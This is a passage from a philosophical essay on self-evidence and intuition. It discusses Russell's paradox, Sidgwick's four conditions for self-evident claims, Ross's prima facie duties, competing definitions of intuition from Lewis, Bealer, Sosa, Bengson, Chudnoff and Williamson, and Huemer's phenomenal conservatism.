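Line 6 has the form "p and not-p", and the only premise is line 1. Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work on arithmetic was with the printer. Frege added an appendix admitting that the law responsible had never seemed as evident to him as his others.

We can keep or drop Euclid's postulate without contradiction, but the principle about sets is false, unless we accept, as Priest does, that some contradictions are true. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo replaced it with the weaker principle that, given a set we already have, the members that meet a condition also form a set. If we start with a set A and collect the members of A that are not members of themselves, Russell's reasoning shows only that the new set is not a member of A. Zermelo's principle is less natural than the one it replaced.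 Mathematicians accept it partly because they can prove what they need with it and nobody has derived a contradiction from it.

Audi's definition allows only truths to be self-evident, so the old principle was never self-evident, however evident it seemed. The definition would not have helped a logician in 1900 tell a self-evident principle from one that only seemed so.

### Sidgwick's four conditions

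Sidgwick had proposed a set of checks in *Methods of Ethics*. He thought that a claim which seems self-evident is as certain as we can hope for if it meets four conditions:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other claims we accept as self-evident.
4. Nobody denies it, apart from people we have more reason to suspect of a mistake than ourselves.

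Sidgwick thought that reflection was especially necessary in ethics because habit and desire can both be mistaken for intuition. "Whatever we desire we are apt to pronounce desirable", he wrote. Habit is harder to detect. A well-brought-up person sees what is polite as immediately and clearly as she sees what is right, and feels no need of a further reason. She realises only on reflection that the rules of politeness rest on the customs of her society. We can usually find something just as conventional in other people's morality, so we should suspect the same of our own.

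Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, suggests that Sidgwick stated the second condition carelessly, so that a claim which met it may seem to need no further checks. On Hurka's reading, reflection establishes that a person really has an intuition, rather than a wish or a familiar opinion. The intuition may still be false, so she must also compare it with her other intuitions and with other people's.

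Sidgwick did not think that meeting all four conditions guaranteed truth. According to Skelton (2025), in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, Sidgwick offered them as precautions based on how people had caught mistakes before. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, argued that the conditions only remove errors, so a philosopher who learns that others agree with her gains no new reason for her belief. He changed his mind in the later book, where he thinks that agreement and consistency may also make an intuition more certain, though they still do not guarantee that it is true.

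The principles about wholes, parallels and sets show how this can happen:

| Condition | Whole greater than part | Parallel postulate | Every condition determines a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear terms | Not met: "greater" has two meanings | Met | Apparently met |
| Careful reflection | Met, for anyone thinking only of finite collections | Doubtful: many thought it needed a proof | Apparently met, though Frege had misgivings |
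| Consistency | Not met, if collections that pair off are equal | Met | Not met: it contradicts itself |
| No unexplained disagreement | Apparently met before Galileo | Met until the nineteenth century | Few objected before Russell |

In 1900, a careful logician could have applied all four tests to the principle about sets and found no clear reason to reject it. The principle was inconsistent, but the third test reveals this only if someone thinks of the right condition to try. The parallel postulate does fairly well on every test, yet it does not describe physical space exactly. So the tests can screen out bad candidates, but a claim that passes them may still have a fault nobody has found.

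### "Always tell the truth"

Sidgwick had a personal reason to think hard about honesty. His fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, required him to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles of the Church of England, and he resigned in 1869 because he no longer believed all of them. Even so, he decided that the duty to tell the truth was not self-evident.

People generally agree about this duty until they ask exactly what it requires. It might rule out only false statements, or also true statements that we expect to mislead. Skelton imagines a parent who has found a better childminder. The parent tells the old one, Melanie, that his schedule has changed and that he no longer wants her services. Both statements are true, but he knows she will conclude that he is letting her go because of the schedule change. It is not clear from common sense whether he has done his duty.

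Most people also allow some lies, for instance to a robber or to a sick person whom bad news might harm. We could add these exceptions to the rule against lying, but people disagree about which ones belong, and each addition makes it harder to believe that anyone simply sees the whole rule to be true. Sidgwick thought the exceptions pointed to some more basic principle by which we decide when a lie is justified.

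A strict moralist could reject all exceptions. One familiar argument from Kant is that if everybody knew that lying was permitted in certain circumstances, nobody would believe what people said in them, and the lies would be useless. Sidgwick answered that a loss of trust is sometimes good, for example when it stops rogues from taking advantage of honest people. Kant himself once allowed a lie to a robber who demands to know whether there is money in the house.

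So the vague rule is not clear enough, the precise versions provoke disagreement, and on reflection the rule seems to depend on something else. Sidgwick denied that it was an axiom but still thought it a good guide for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances.

### Sidgwick's own axioms

Sidgwick thought that some more abstract principles did better:

- **Justice.** If an action is right for me and wrong for you, there must be some difference between us or our circumstances, besides our being two different people.
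- **Prudence.** It is unreasonable to care more about one moment of my life than another merely because it comes earlier or later.
- **Benevolence.** I ought to regard anyone else's good as much as my own, unless it is smaller or I am less able to know about it or bring it about.

Sidgwick preferred his axiom of justice to the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, because someone might want help in doing wrong and be willing to help others do wrong in return. His axiom of prudence permits us to prefer a present good because it is more certain, but not just because it is present. He derived benevolence from his principle about the point of view of the universe and the further intuition that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not only at a part of it.

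The principle of justice passes the tests most easily, but only because it rules out so little. A parent who lets her older child stay up later can accept it, and so can a bigot who thinks skin colour is a relevant difference.

Hurka uses an example of Parfit's against Sidgwick's axiom of prudence. A patient with temporary amnesia learns that he either had a long and very painful operation yesterday or will have a shorter and less painful one today. He hopes that he had the long one, although that would mean more pain in his life. His hope seems reasonable, yet he cares less about a pain merely because it is past. Sidgwick could avoid the objection by limiting the axiom to choices, since nobody can choose what has already happened, but his wording covers any difference between earlier and later.

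The principle of benevolence does not make clear how to add up the good of different people. Suppose one policy would result in 10 people with a happiness of 8 each, and another in 20 people with a happiness of 5 each. The first gives the higher average, but the second gives the higher total, 100 against 80. Sidgwick chose the total, but that choice is not self-evident.

Philosophers also disagree a good deal about benevolence. Sidgwick claimed that a "plain man" would say without hesitation that it is wrong to sacrifice someone else's greater happiness for his own. Parfit, who admired few moral philosophers more than Sidgwick, called this "simply false". Sidgwick relied mainly on Kant and Samuel Clarke, an early eighteenth-century English moralist, to show that philosophers agreed with him. Hurka reasonably doubts that two philosophers are enough to show a consensus.

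### Egoism against benevolence

Sidgwick worried most about the third condition. He said that rational egoism, the view that a person ought to aim only at her own greatest happiness, implies his axiom of prudence. He also said that utilitarianism, the view that we ought to aim at the greatest happiness of everyone, needs his axiom of benevolence. The axiom of prudence as stated above does not conflict with benevolence, because a utilitarian can also ignore the difference between now and later. But Hurka and Skelton both argue that Sidgwick meant something stronger by prudence, namely that each person ought to aim at her own good on the whole.

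Skelton gives an example in which this stronger principle conflicts with benevolence. Bloggs has promised some medicine to Jones. Bloggs then comes down with an illness that will cause him mild pain for a few months if he goes without the medicine. Jones has a severe form of the same illness and would suffer much more without it. Keeping the medicine is best for Bloggs, but giving it away is best overall. If each principle settles what he ought to do, all things considered, he ought both to keep it and to give it away. He cannot do both, so at least one of the principles must be wrong.

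Sidgwick could not decide between egoism and universal benevolence. He thought he could persuade an egoist who said that her happiness was good from the point of view of the universe, because from there it is no more important than anyone else's. But this argument does not work against an egoist who says only that her happiness is good *for her*.

He also saw that the egoist has a similar problem. If she asks why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's, we can ask her why she should give up a pleasure now for a greater one in ten years. She will reply that both pleasures are hers. Someone who doubts that this matters could accept reasons to satisfy his present aims while rejecting both prudence and benevolence.

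Sidgwick looked for facts that would remove the conflict. If Bloggs were very fond of Jones, he might be happier giving the medicine away, but few people are fond enough of strangers to die for them gladly. If God rewarded people in an afterlife for promoting the general good, doing so would always be in their interest. Sidgwick helped found the Society for Psychical Research in 1882, partly hoping to find evidence of life after death, but never found any that satisfied him. He called the conflict the "dualism of practical reason" and ended his book without resolving it.

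### Duties other things equal

Sidgwick's problem depends on treating each principle as settling what to do. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) gave moral principles a more modest role by introducing prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is something that would be a person's actual duty if no other morally important consideration outweighed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this the most innovative part of his theory.

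Suppose I have promised to meet a friend for something trivial, and on the way I come across an accident whose victims I could help. I ought, other things equal, to keep my promise, and I ought, other things equal, to help the victims. These claims do not contradict each other, just as a house can be both cheap and too far from work. Ross thought that in this case I should help, but that the promise still counts. As Hurka notes, I should feel some regret at breaking it and may owe my friend something to make up for it.

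Ross listed duties to keep promises, relieve distress, make amends for past wrongs, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit, improve oneself and avoid harming others. He denied that these are all forms of a single duty to produce as much good as possible. He thought that if I could do exactly as much good by breaking a promise as by keeping it, I ought to keep it. He found it "as self-evident as anything could be" that making a promise gives someone a moral claim on us. He said he could not prove this to readers who disagreed and could only ask them to reflect again. He thought we have only a considered opinion, not self-evident knowledge, about which duty is weightier in a particular case.

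Ross also compared the moral order with the structure expressed in the axioms of geometry or arithmetic, in a passage quoted in *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*. By 1930 this comparison could weaken the case for self-evident moral principles as well as support it, since mathematicians had several consistent geometries and physicists no longer treated Euclid's as an exact description of space.

Ross's idea helps with the duty to tell the truth, because "Other things equal, tell the truth" doesn't require a list of exceptions, and a justified lie to a robber is not a counterexample to it. But the idea does not settle what the parent owed Melanie. Hurka accepts that Sidgwick had a serious objection here. If we can just see that promises bind us, it is odd that we cannot see whether a promise still binds us after the person we made it to has died.

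Hurka nevertheless thinks that Sidgwick was unfair to common-sense morality, mainly because he did not clearly grasp the idea of a duty that holds other things being equal. Sidgwick treated conflicts between duties as if they were contradictions. He also argued that since we allow lies that benefit an invalid, we must be deciding by the consequences alone. But most people would allow a lie only for a large benefit, not a slight one, which is what we should expect if honesty has some weight of its own.

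Hurka also accuses Sidgwick of applying his tests unevenly. Sidgwick objected that we cannot weigh ordinary duties precisely, but treated the difficulty of comparing pleasures as a practical inconvenience. His axioms also shift between two meanings. On the weaker reading, we ought to promote everyone's good *other things equal*. Kant could agree with this, but it is not enough to establish utilitarianism. On the stronger reading, we ought to do so *whatever else is at stake*. This permits killing an innocent person whenever others would gain slightly more than he loses, which Kant rejected, as most people do.

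Sidgwick asked only that principles meet his conditions approximately, so he could defend himself by saying that benevolence comes closer to meeting them than the duty to keep promises does. As Skelton points out, he also admitted that he had shown only that benevolence is an axiom, not that it is the supreme one. But to reach utilitarianism he had to show that no other duty is basic, and if Hurka is right, his arguments for that fail against duties of Ross's kind.

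In *The Methods of Ethics*, an article named after Sidgwick's book, Crisp (2018) thinks the demand for clarity is too strict. Applying any principle takes judgement, and even someone who wants only the more enjoyable of two desserts has to judge which one that is. Crisp suggests that Sidgwick could have kept both prudence and benevolence as reasons whose weight depends on the circumstances. Bloggs would then have a reason to keep the medicine and a reason to give it to Jones, without contradiction. He would still have to decide which reason was stronger, and two people who accepted both principles could disagree about that. An egoist would reject this view, because she denies that Jones's pain gives Bloggs any reason. Crisp thinks she is mistaken, but admits he cannot show that every egoist is a worse judge of the matter than he is.

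## What an intuition is

Ross asked readers who doubted his principles to reflect on them again and see whether they seemed true. Philosophers disagree about what happens in a person's mind when a claim seems true in this way. Anyone who defines an intuition as a state in which a proposition seems true on reflection is taking a side, because some philosophers think intuitions are just beliefs or inclinations to believe.

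Two examples help test the rival definitions. A logician no longer believes that every condition determines a set, because she knows that Russell's contradiction refutes this principle, but it still seems true whenever she considers it. A chess master glances at a position and judges that moving his knight is best before working out any replies. We would naturally say that both have intuitions, but several of the definitions exclude one of them.

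### Beliefs

David Lewis gave the simplest account when he wrote that our intuitions "are simply opinions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a definition from this remark, on which someone has the intuition that p if and only if she believes that p. This definition has the advantage of not requiring a new kind of mental state. The chess master has an intuition on this definition, but the logician doesn't, because she thinks the principle is false. The definition also counts too many beliefs as intuitions. I don't seem to have an intuition when I believe that I am hungry, or when I accept a theorem because I have followed a long proof.

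Michael Devitt and Hilary Kornblith favour a narrower account, on which an intuition is a belief formed without conscious inference from other beliefs. This excludes the theorem but includes the chess master, and it is close to the way many psychologists use the word. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) studied intuition by having 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, evaluate chess problems. But Devitt and Kornblith's account also includes my belief that it is raining, formed by looking out of the window. Its defenders could add that the belief must not come from perception or memory, but adding conditions cannot make the account include the logician, who doesn't have the belief at all.

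They could instead insist that the logician does believe the principle. The philosopher Marcus William Hunt points out that some beliefs survive strong evidence against them, such as smokers' comforting beliefs about smoking, and that a person may hold two conflicting beliefs. Perhaps the logician both believes and disbelieves the principle. But a smoker shows his belief by continuing to smoke, whereas the logician never uses the principle in a proof and would bet against it. If she does believe it, her belief has almost none of the usual effects of a belief.

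### Seemings

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are equally long, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer. Someone who measures the lines will stop believing that it is longer, but it will still look longer to her. How the lines look to her is therefore not a belief about their length.

Bealer (1999) argues in *A Theory of the A Priori* that intuitions resemble the illusion in this respect. It seems to him that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and that the same goes for every other sentence. He doesn't believe this general principle, because he knows that it leads to a contradiction when applied to the liar sentence, but it still seems true to him. He also believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, though they seem to him neither true nor false. He concludes that an intuition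 is an intellectual seeming, a conscious state that is neither a belief nor a sense experience.

He illustrates this with one of de Morgan's laws, a simple law of logic. For example, if it is neither raining nor snowing, then it is not raining and it is not snowing. Stated in symbols, the law may at first seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's thought it suddenly seems true. Michael Huemer also holds that intuitions are intellectual seemings.

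Hunt objects that intuitions often fade when people change their minds. To some utilitarians, killing one person to save five no longer even seems wrong. But Bealer needs only one clear case of intuition without belief to show that the two are different. Hunt replies that such cases may be special to mathematics and logic, and that other so-called intuitions could still be beliefs, which the logician's case does not rule out.

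The chess master's case is harder for this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that an expert may simply *see* more than a novice, in which case the master's judgment would be perception. In *Forming Impressions* on The Brains Blog, Elijah Chudnoff instead classes the master's sense of a good move as expert intuition, though he counts a radiologist's sense that an X-ray is abnormal as expert perception.

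*In Search of Intuition* (Chudnoff 2019) also denies that intuitions have to be fast. Most people need to think for a moment about the claim that if a is less than 1, then 2 − 2a is greater than 0. They may then see for themselves that it is true, without relying on a proof. Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists who define intuitions as products of quick, automatic thinking would not count this as an intuition.

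### Inclinations to believe

Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that move us towards a belief without "taking us all the way to acceptance". This could be generalised to say that someone has the intuition that p if and only if she is disposed to believe that p. On that account, the logician has the intuition if she still feels tempted to believe the principle but resists. But if I would believe that there is a dog behind me on turning round, then I am also disposed to believe it now, and I don't have an intuition that a dog is there.

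Ernest Sosa's version requires that the person be disposed to believe p merely because she understands it. This excludes the dog, but also the chess master. A beginner who knows the rules can understand "moving the knight is best" without being inclined to believe it. The master's inclination comes from long experience as well as from understanding. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that experts consider about as many moves as novices and look about as far ahead, but consider better moves.

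Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, describes two people to show that intuitions and inclinations can come apart:

- Professor Smith is convinced that everything is physical. When she imagines a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a person with no consciousness, it still strikes her that there could be one. But she distrusts such impressions so much that she no longer feels any temptation to believe it.
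- Dr Jones has read decisive evidence against his theory about why a species of locust died out. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he still feels inclined to believe it because he badly wants it to be right.

Sosa can set Dr Jones aside because Jones's inclination comes from a wish, not from understanding. Professor Smith is the more important case. Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux suggest that other forces can cancel out an inclination, as when two equal teams pull against each other in a tug of war. Smith may therefore have some inclination to believe that zombies are possible even if she has none overall.

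In *What Intuitions Are Like*, Chudnoff (2011) replies that if this inclination is unconscious, it can't be the intuition, which is conscious, and if it is conscious, the person should be able to notice it. He knows what it is like to feel pulled both ways about whether the Senate will pass a bill, and he finds nothing like that when he considers a principle about sets that he knows is false. This is a good reply if he is right about his own mind, but other philosophers report feeling the inclination he says is missing.

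### Seeming necessary

Bealer holds that a *rational* intuition must present its content as necessary. For example, "if it is raining, then it is not the case that it is not raining" seems as if it could not have been otherwise. We also expect a house to fall when someone undermines it, and physicists call this sort of expectation "physical intuition". Bealer doesn't count it as rational intuition, because the house could conceivably stay where it is or even rise into the air.

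The logician's intuition passes the test because the principle about sets seems to hold necessarily, even though it is false. The chess master's intuition probably fails. The rules and the position determine whether his move wins, just as the numbers determine the answer to a sum, but to him the move only looks good and doesn't seem bound to win.

The requirement can exclude people with no training in philosophy. A child may find it obvious that three is more than two and yet have no concept of necessity. If a rational intuition is a state in which something seems *necessarily* true, she can't have one. Joel Pust proposed that it is enough for the claim to seem true, provided it would seem necessary if she considered whether it was. On this view the child can have a rational intuition, but whether she is having one now may depend on what she would think later, so she can't always tell just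 by attending to her present state.

### Seeming to see why it is true

Chudnoff thinks that when we have an intuition, a claim seems true and we also seem to be aware of what makes it true. Perception can have both features too. When I look at my red car, I seem to see that it is red, and I also seem to see its redness, which makes it true that it is red. When I look at the speedometer, I may seem to see that the car is going at 60 miles an hour, but I don't seem to see what makes that true, because the reading on the dial only indicates the speed.

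Chudnoff defines intuition similarly. Whenever someone has an intuition that p, some claim q, which may be p itself, seems true to her, and in the same experience she seems to be intellectually aware of something that makes q true. His example is Albert, who wonders whether every diameter of a circle is a line of symmetry. Albert imagines folding a circle along one diameter and then another. Suddenly his thoughts fit together, and he seems to grasp that the claim is true because of what circles and diameters are.

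Many intuitions don't feel like Albert's. It seems true that 1 + 1 = 2, or that lying is wrong, other things being equal, but we have no obvious awareness of what makes it true. Chudnoff replies that we may be recalling an old belief rather than having a new intuition, or that the awareness may be dim, like a glimpse of a friend across a smoky club. Either reply could be right, but together they make it hard to say what would count as an intuition without this awareness.

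Bengson also compares intuitions with perceptual experiences but doesn't require an apparent awareness of what makes the claim true. He calls both *presentations*, conscious states in which things strike a person as being a certain way. For example, 1,729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1 + 1,728 and 729 + 1,000). Someone can believe this because she has looked it up or done the arithmetic. In Bengson's story, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan saw it immediately. Both believe it, but only Ramanujan had the impression that it was so. Bengson adds that presentations are involuntary, vary in clarity, and make the matching belief seem reasonable to the person who has them.

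| An intuition is... | Does the logician have one? | Does the chess master have one? |
|---|---|---|
| a belief (Lewis) | No | Yes |
| a belief formed without conscious inference (Devitt, Kornblith) | No | Yes |
| an inclination to believe (van Inwagen) | Only if she still feels inclined | Yes |
| an inclination based on understanding alone (Sosa) | Only if she still feels inclined | No |
| an intellectual seeming (Bealer, Huemer) | Yes | Yes, unless it is trained perception |
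| an intellectual seeming that something is necessary (Bealer's rational intuition) | Yes | Probably not |
| a presentation (Bengson) | Yes | Yes, if the move strikes him as best |
| a presentation with an apparent awareness of what makes a claim true (Chudnoff) | Yes | Yes, if he also seems aware of what makes the move good |

### Williamson's denial

Timothy Williamson looked for intellectual seemings in his own mind and didn't find any. In a story by Edmund Gettier, a man has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck. Most philosophers have the intuition that the man doesn't know. Williamson wrote that he was "aware of no intellectual seeming beyond my conscious inclination to believe" that the man doesn't know. He said the same of the principle about sets, though he resists that inclination because he knows better.

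Chudnoff answers that Williamson may have missed intuitions because he was looking for something separate from a person's thoughts and imaginings. Chudnoff thinks an intuition consists of those thoughts and imaginings when they fit together in the right way, just as a statue consists of its clay and isn't a further object beside it. Similarly, a melody isn't an extra sound on top of the notes. We hear the notes as a melody when, for instance, the earlier ones raise expectations that the later ones fulfil.

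This ingenious answer narrows the dispute, because Williamson can agree that Albert has all these thoughts and images and deny only that they add up to a further experience. Chudnoff doesn't say what conditions they must meet to add up to one. Bengson argues more modestly that introspection alone can't settle the matter, because people often fail to notice features of their experience even when told what to look for. That protects his view from Williamson's report, but it also weakens the support he can draw from his own report.

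Williamson also argued from how philosophers talk. They call it counterintuitive to deny that there are mountains, but nobody has an intellectual seeming that there are mountains. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that "counterintuitive" may mean only that the denial conflicts with something we have excellent reason to believe. Bengson adds that how people use the word "intuition" matters less than whether the state he describes exists.

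*Interpreting intuitions* challenges both sides by arguing that many reactions to stories like Gettier's are feelings with no definite content, which people have to interpret in light of what they already believe. If so, the feeling about Gettier's story isn't yet a belief, an inclination to believe or a seeming that the man doesn't know.

### How far intuition feels like perception

In *The Problem of Intuitive Presence*, Egler (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that intuitions and perceptual experiences share a distinctive feel, and finds a puzzle in this. When we look at an apple, we seem to see a whole apple, even though we receive light only from its front and a carefully placed piece of peel would look the same. Similarly, when most people think about the claim that two circles can have at most two points in common, they picture a single pair of overlapping circles, and it then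 seems to them that the claim holds for *every* pair. The step from one pair to all pairs needs an explanation.

If background beliefs or a quick inference explain the puzzle, intuitions may be less direct than the comparison with perception suggests. Egler sketches a different explanation and doesn't draw that conclusion. The puzzle also arises for perception, so it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

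Richard Manning doubts Chudnoff's description of perception. He thinks it is false to experience to say that someone looking at a cat on a mat is aware of what makes it true that an orange thing of a certain shape is on a flat one, but not of what makes it true that *the cat is on the mat*. If he is right, Chudnoff needs a better account of seeing before he can model intuition on it. The objection is less of a threat to Bengson's version, which doesn't depend on an awareness of what makes claims true. Philosophers continue to defend intuitions as a separate kind of state. Most recently, Moffett (2025) argues in *The Indispensability of Intuitions* that doing without them would undermine much of our knowledge, both in philosophy and outside it.

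### What depends on the definition

A questionnaire can measure intuitions about as well as any other opinion if they are beliefs, but it may miss them if they are seemings. The logician would tick "false" if asked whether every condition determines a set, although the principle seems true to her. Other people might guess, or work out an answer from a theory. Bengson imagines someone who reliably chooses the right answer when forced to choose, though neither answer strikes her as true. Bealer accordingly says that we can learn little about intuitions in his sense from the work of psychologists such as Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

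Survey designers could respond by asking people how things seem to them as well as what they think. Bealer's position also creates a problem for his claim that our simple intuitions about particular cases are impressively reliable on the whole, because that claim is harder to support if we can't easily find out what intuitions people have.

On nearly all these accounts, intuitions can be mistaken, since beliefs and seemings can be false and inclinations can lead to false beliefs. Kirk Ludwig's account may be an exception. He defines an intuition as a belief formed solely on the basis of competence with the concepts involved. If the concepts aren't defective, and competence guarantees that beliefs formed this way are true, a false belief can't be an intuition. But then a person must find out whether her belief is mistaken before she can know whether it is an intuition.

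It is more natural to say that intuitions can be wrong and that people can sometimes improve them. Most people have the intuition that a curve can't pass through every point of a square, because a line has no width and must leave gaps. Giuseppe Peano proved in 1890 that one can. David Hilbert soon gave an example that is easier to grasp:

1. Divide the square into four quarters and draw a path that visits each.
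2. Divide each quarter into four and draw a path that visits all sixteen.
3. Continue in the same way, so that the small squares shrink towards points and the paths approach a limit.

The limit is a curve that passes through every point in the square. The mathematician Hans Hahn took such examples to show that intuition is wholly unreliable, while Benoit Mandelbrot thought we could train it. Chudnoff sides with Mandelbrot, because it can come to seem true that the curve exists once we think about the shrinking squares instead of trying to picture the finished curve.

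The choice of definition also affects whether an intuition can be evidence for the belief that goes with it. If Lewis is right, "I believe it because I have the intuition" means "I believe it because I believe it", which gives no reason. Opinions about particular cases could still support a general theory, but those opinions would need other support. An inclination is different from the belief it leads to, but Dr Jones's inclination gives him no reason to believe his theory about the locusts. If Bealer or Bengson is right, an intuition is a conscious state separate from the belief, and it could be evidence for the belief as the look of a wall can be evidence of its colour. But being separate isn't enough to make it evidence, since a wish is also separate from the belief it encourages.

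## How an intuition could justify a belief

If an intuition gives someone a reason to believe something, it must have some feature that a wish lacks. The simplest proposal is that a claim's seeming true to someone is enough to give them a reason to believe it.

### If it seems true

According to Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to a person, then in the absence of defeaters she has at least some justification for believing it. The seeming provides this justification by itself, without help from beliefs about how reliable such seemings are. Pryor's dogmatism makes the same claim about perception, and Huemer extends it to memory and intuition. His example of an intuition in *Evidence Is Seemings* is that if a = b and b = c, then a = c, which seems obvious to someone who thinks about it.

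Like Bergmann, Huemer appeals to hallucinations. If someone has a perfectly realistic hallucination of a porcupine, it seems reasonable for her to believe that a porcupine is there. Huemer concludes that the appearance justifies her belief without any real contact with the object.

Huemer also argues that only appearances can affect justification. If something else could, two claims might seem to someone equally correct, reliable and free of objections, and yet she ought to believe only one of them. She would have to say that she believed the first and not the second for no apparent reason, and Huemer thinks no rational person could say this. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, can reply that people don't always know which of their beliefs are justified.

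His best-known argument is that rejecting phenomenal conservatism is self-defeating. McCain and Moretti, in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, reconstruct it roughly like this:

1. With a few irrelevant exceptions, all beliefs rest directly or indirectly on how things seem.
2. If a belief rests on something that can't justify it, the belief is unjustified.
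3. So if seemings can't justify believing what seems true, no belief is justified.
4. If phenomenal conservatism is false, seemings can't justify believing what seems true.
5. So if phenomenal conservatism is false, no belief is justified, including the belief that it is false.

Huemer's first premise is that our beliefs are based on how things seem to us, except for those that come from wishful thinking, blind faith and the like. He defends it by tracing inferences back to where they began. A detective may believe a suspect is guilty because of DNA from the crime scene, but she relies on an investigator who seemed to see a hair there.

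McCain and Moretti reject the fourth step. Phenomenal conservatism is the view that a seeming justifies a belief *by itself*, so someone can reject it and still think that seemings justify beliefs when some further condition holds. This reply is convincing. The argument would not trouble Sextus either, because he could accept its conclusion and agree that no belief is justified. It is more effective against a philosopher who dismisses all seemings as worthless, because he needs to explain what justifies his own premises.

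McCain and Moretti prefer an argument from Matthew McGrath. Suppose something seems true to someone who has no evidence against it and no evidence that the seeming is unreliable. Disbelieving it would be perverse, and McGrath thinks suspending judgement would also be unreasonable, so she should believe it. But suspending judgement is unreasonable only if the seeming gives her some justification for the belief, which is the point in dispute.

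### Seemings with a bad history

Chudnoff (2010), in *The nature of intuitive justification*, discusses Peter Markie's story about two people panning for gold. Both look at a gold nugget. It seems to be gold to one because she has learned to recognise gold, and to the other because he badly wants to find some. Phenomenal conservatism implies that both have some justification for believing it is gold. Markie thinks only the expert does.

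Intuitions can have equally bad histories. A man raised to despise foreigners may find it self-evident that their suffering matters less than his neighbours'. A utilitarian's theory may gradually change her reactions until killing one person to save five seems right to her, and she may then offer this intuition as evidence for utilitarianism. It would be strange if a theory could gain support from an intuition it had produced.

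Huemer accepts that seemings with a bad history can justify beliefs. He compares them to a false diary entry in which someone writes that he petted a black cat that day. Ten years later, having forgotten all about it, he reads the entry and believes it. His belief is justified even if he wrote the entry because of some irrational belief. On this view, the man's belief about foreigners has some justification until he learns that his upbringing explains it, which gives him a defeater.

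The comparison is looser than it looks, because the reader has good reason to think that diaries are usually accurate, whereas phenomenal conservatism requires no such reason for trusting a seeming. But the appeal to defeaters handles many real cases. For example, the utilitarian knows how long she has held her theory, so she already has a reason to discount her new intuition.

Other philosophers hold that a seeming justifies a belief only if it has the right kind of origin. Stratton-Lake requires an intuition to come from understanding, and a reliabilist could require it to come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. These requirements can distinguish the expert from the hopeful prospector, but then the prospector may be unable to discover that his belief is unjustified, however carefully he thinks. Nobody could blame him for believing that he has found gold, but a buyer who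 knew how he had reached that belief would not rely on it when deciding whether to buy the nugget.

### Presenting a claim as true

Another way to exclude wishes is to require more of the experience itself. Chudnoff argues as follows:

1. Perceptual experiences justify beliefs because something seems true in them and the person also seems to be aware of what makes it true.
2. Some intuitions have both features.
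3. So these intuitions justify beliefs for the same reason.

The first premise draws on the difference between seeing that a car is red and reading its speed off a dial. Chudnoff supports the second premise with the claim that any figure with a dent in it can be rounded out into one with a larger area and a shorter perimeter. This may seem neither true nor false at first, but someone who imagines a straight line across the mouth of the dent may suddenly see that it is true. Chudnoff finds it plausible that she then has a reason to believe it.

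An intuition can have both features without any mental picture. For example, the larger of two numbers is half the total of their sum and their difference. With 7 and 3, the sum is 10, the difference is 4, and half of 14 is 7. Adding the difference to the smaller number gives the larger, so adding it to the sum gives twice the larger. Chudnoff distinguishes between finding other claims that support a conclusion and getting clearer about what the conclusion is about. He thinks people can tell the two apart by feel, and that this example is of the second kind, even though it looks like a short proof.

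Bengson holds that an intuition need only present its content as true to justify a belief. He argues that it would be unreasonable to criticise someone for believing what her experience presents as true if she has no reason to question it. This justification doesn't depend on a distinctive sensation, because people can be aware of where their thumb is behind their back without one. Since intuitions also present their content as true, he concludes that they give prima facie justification too.

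A critic could reply that someone may be blameless without having evidence. Bengson answers that a person who, for no reason, believed the opposite of what her experiences presented would be failing as a believer, not just being impractical. That is true, but she could avoid this failure by suspending judgement.

Both accounts easily exclude ordinary wishful thinking. Dr Jones feels drawn to his theory about the locusts, but it no longer strikes him as true, so his wish doesn't justify believing it. The accounts have more trouble excluding a wish or prejudice that changes how things strike someone. If it strikes a man as true that foreigners matter less, he meets Bengson's condition. He may fail Chudnoff's if he doesn't seem to be aware of anything that would make their suffering less important, but prejudiced people often think they see a defect in foreigners that would.

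Chudnoff's condition can also exclude too much. The nugget is gold because of its hidden structure, which nobody panning a river even seems to see. If an experience justifies a claim only when the person seems aware of what makes it true, seeing the nugget doesn't by itself justify the expert's belief any more than the hopeful prospector's. The expert must also rely on what she has learned about how gold looks. Chudnoff leaves open whether to accept this restriction.

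### Possessing a concept fully

Bealer argues separately that intuitions are evidence and that they are connected with the truth. His argument that they are evidence is another self-defeat argument, aimed at followers of Quine who accept only experience as evidence. They also hold that a theory is justified only if it belongs to the simplest theory that explains the evidence, and that this simplest theory is natural science. But these principles use terms such as "justified" and "evidence", which natural science in its simplest form neither contains nor defines. So the principles are unjustified by their own standard. An empiricist might avoid this result by letting the best theory include claims about evidence, though Bealer thinks such attempts face similar problems.

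He then asks what makes something a basic source of evidence, and argues that reliability is not enough. He imagines a creature that makes correct guesses about very difficult mathematics, because distant beings of far greater intelligence cause its guesses by telepathy. The creature knows nothing about them. When it guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it still has no reason to believe the theorem. Bealer concludes that the connection between a basic source of evidence and the truth must be necessary, and argues that intuition has such a connection:

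1. A source of evidence is basic if, necessarily, people who theorised about what it told them under good enough mental conditions would correctly sort most of it into true and false.
2. Someone possesses a concept fully only if she could reach the truth about it by theorising from her intuitions under such conditions.
3. So intuitions about fully possessed concepts have the required connection with the truth.
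4. So intuition is a basic source of evidence.

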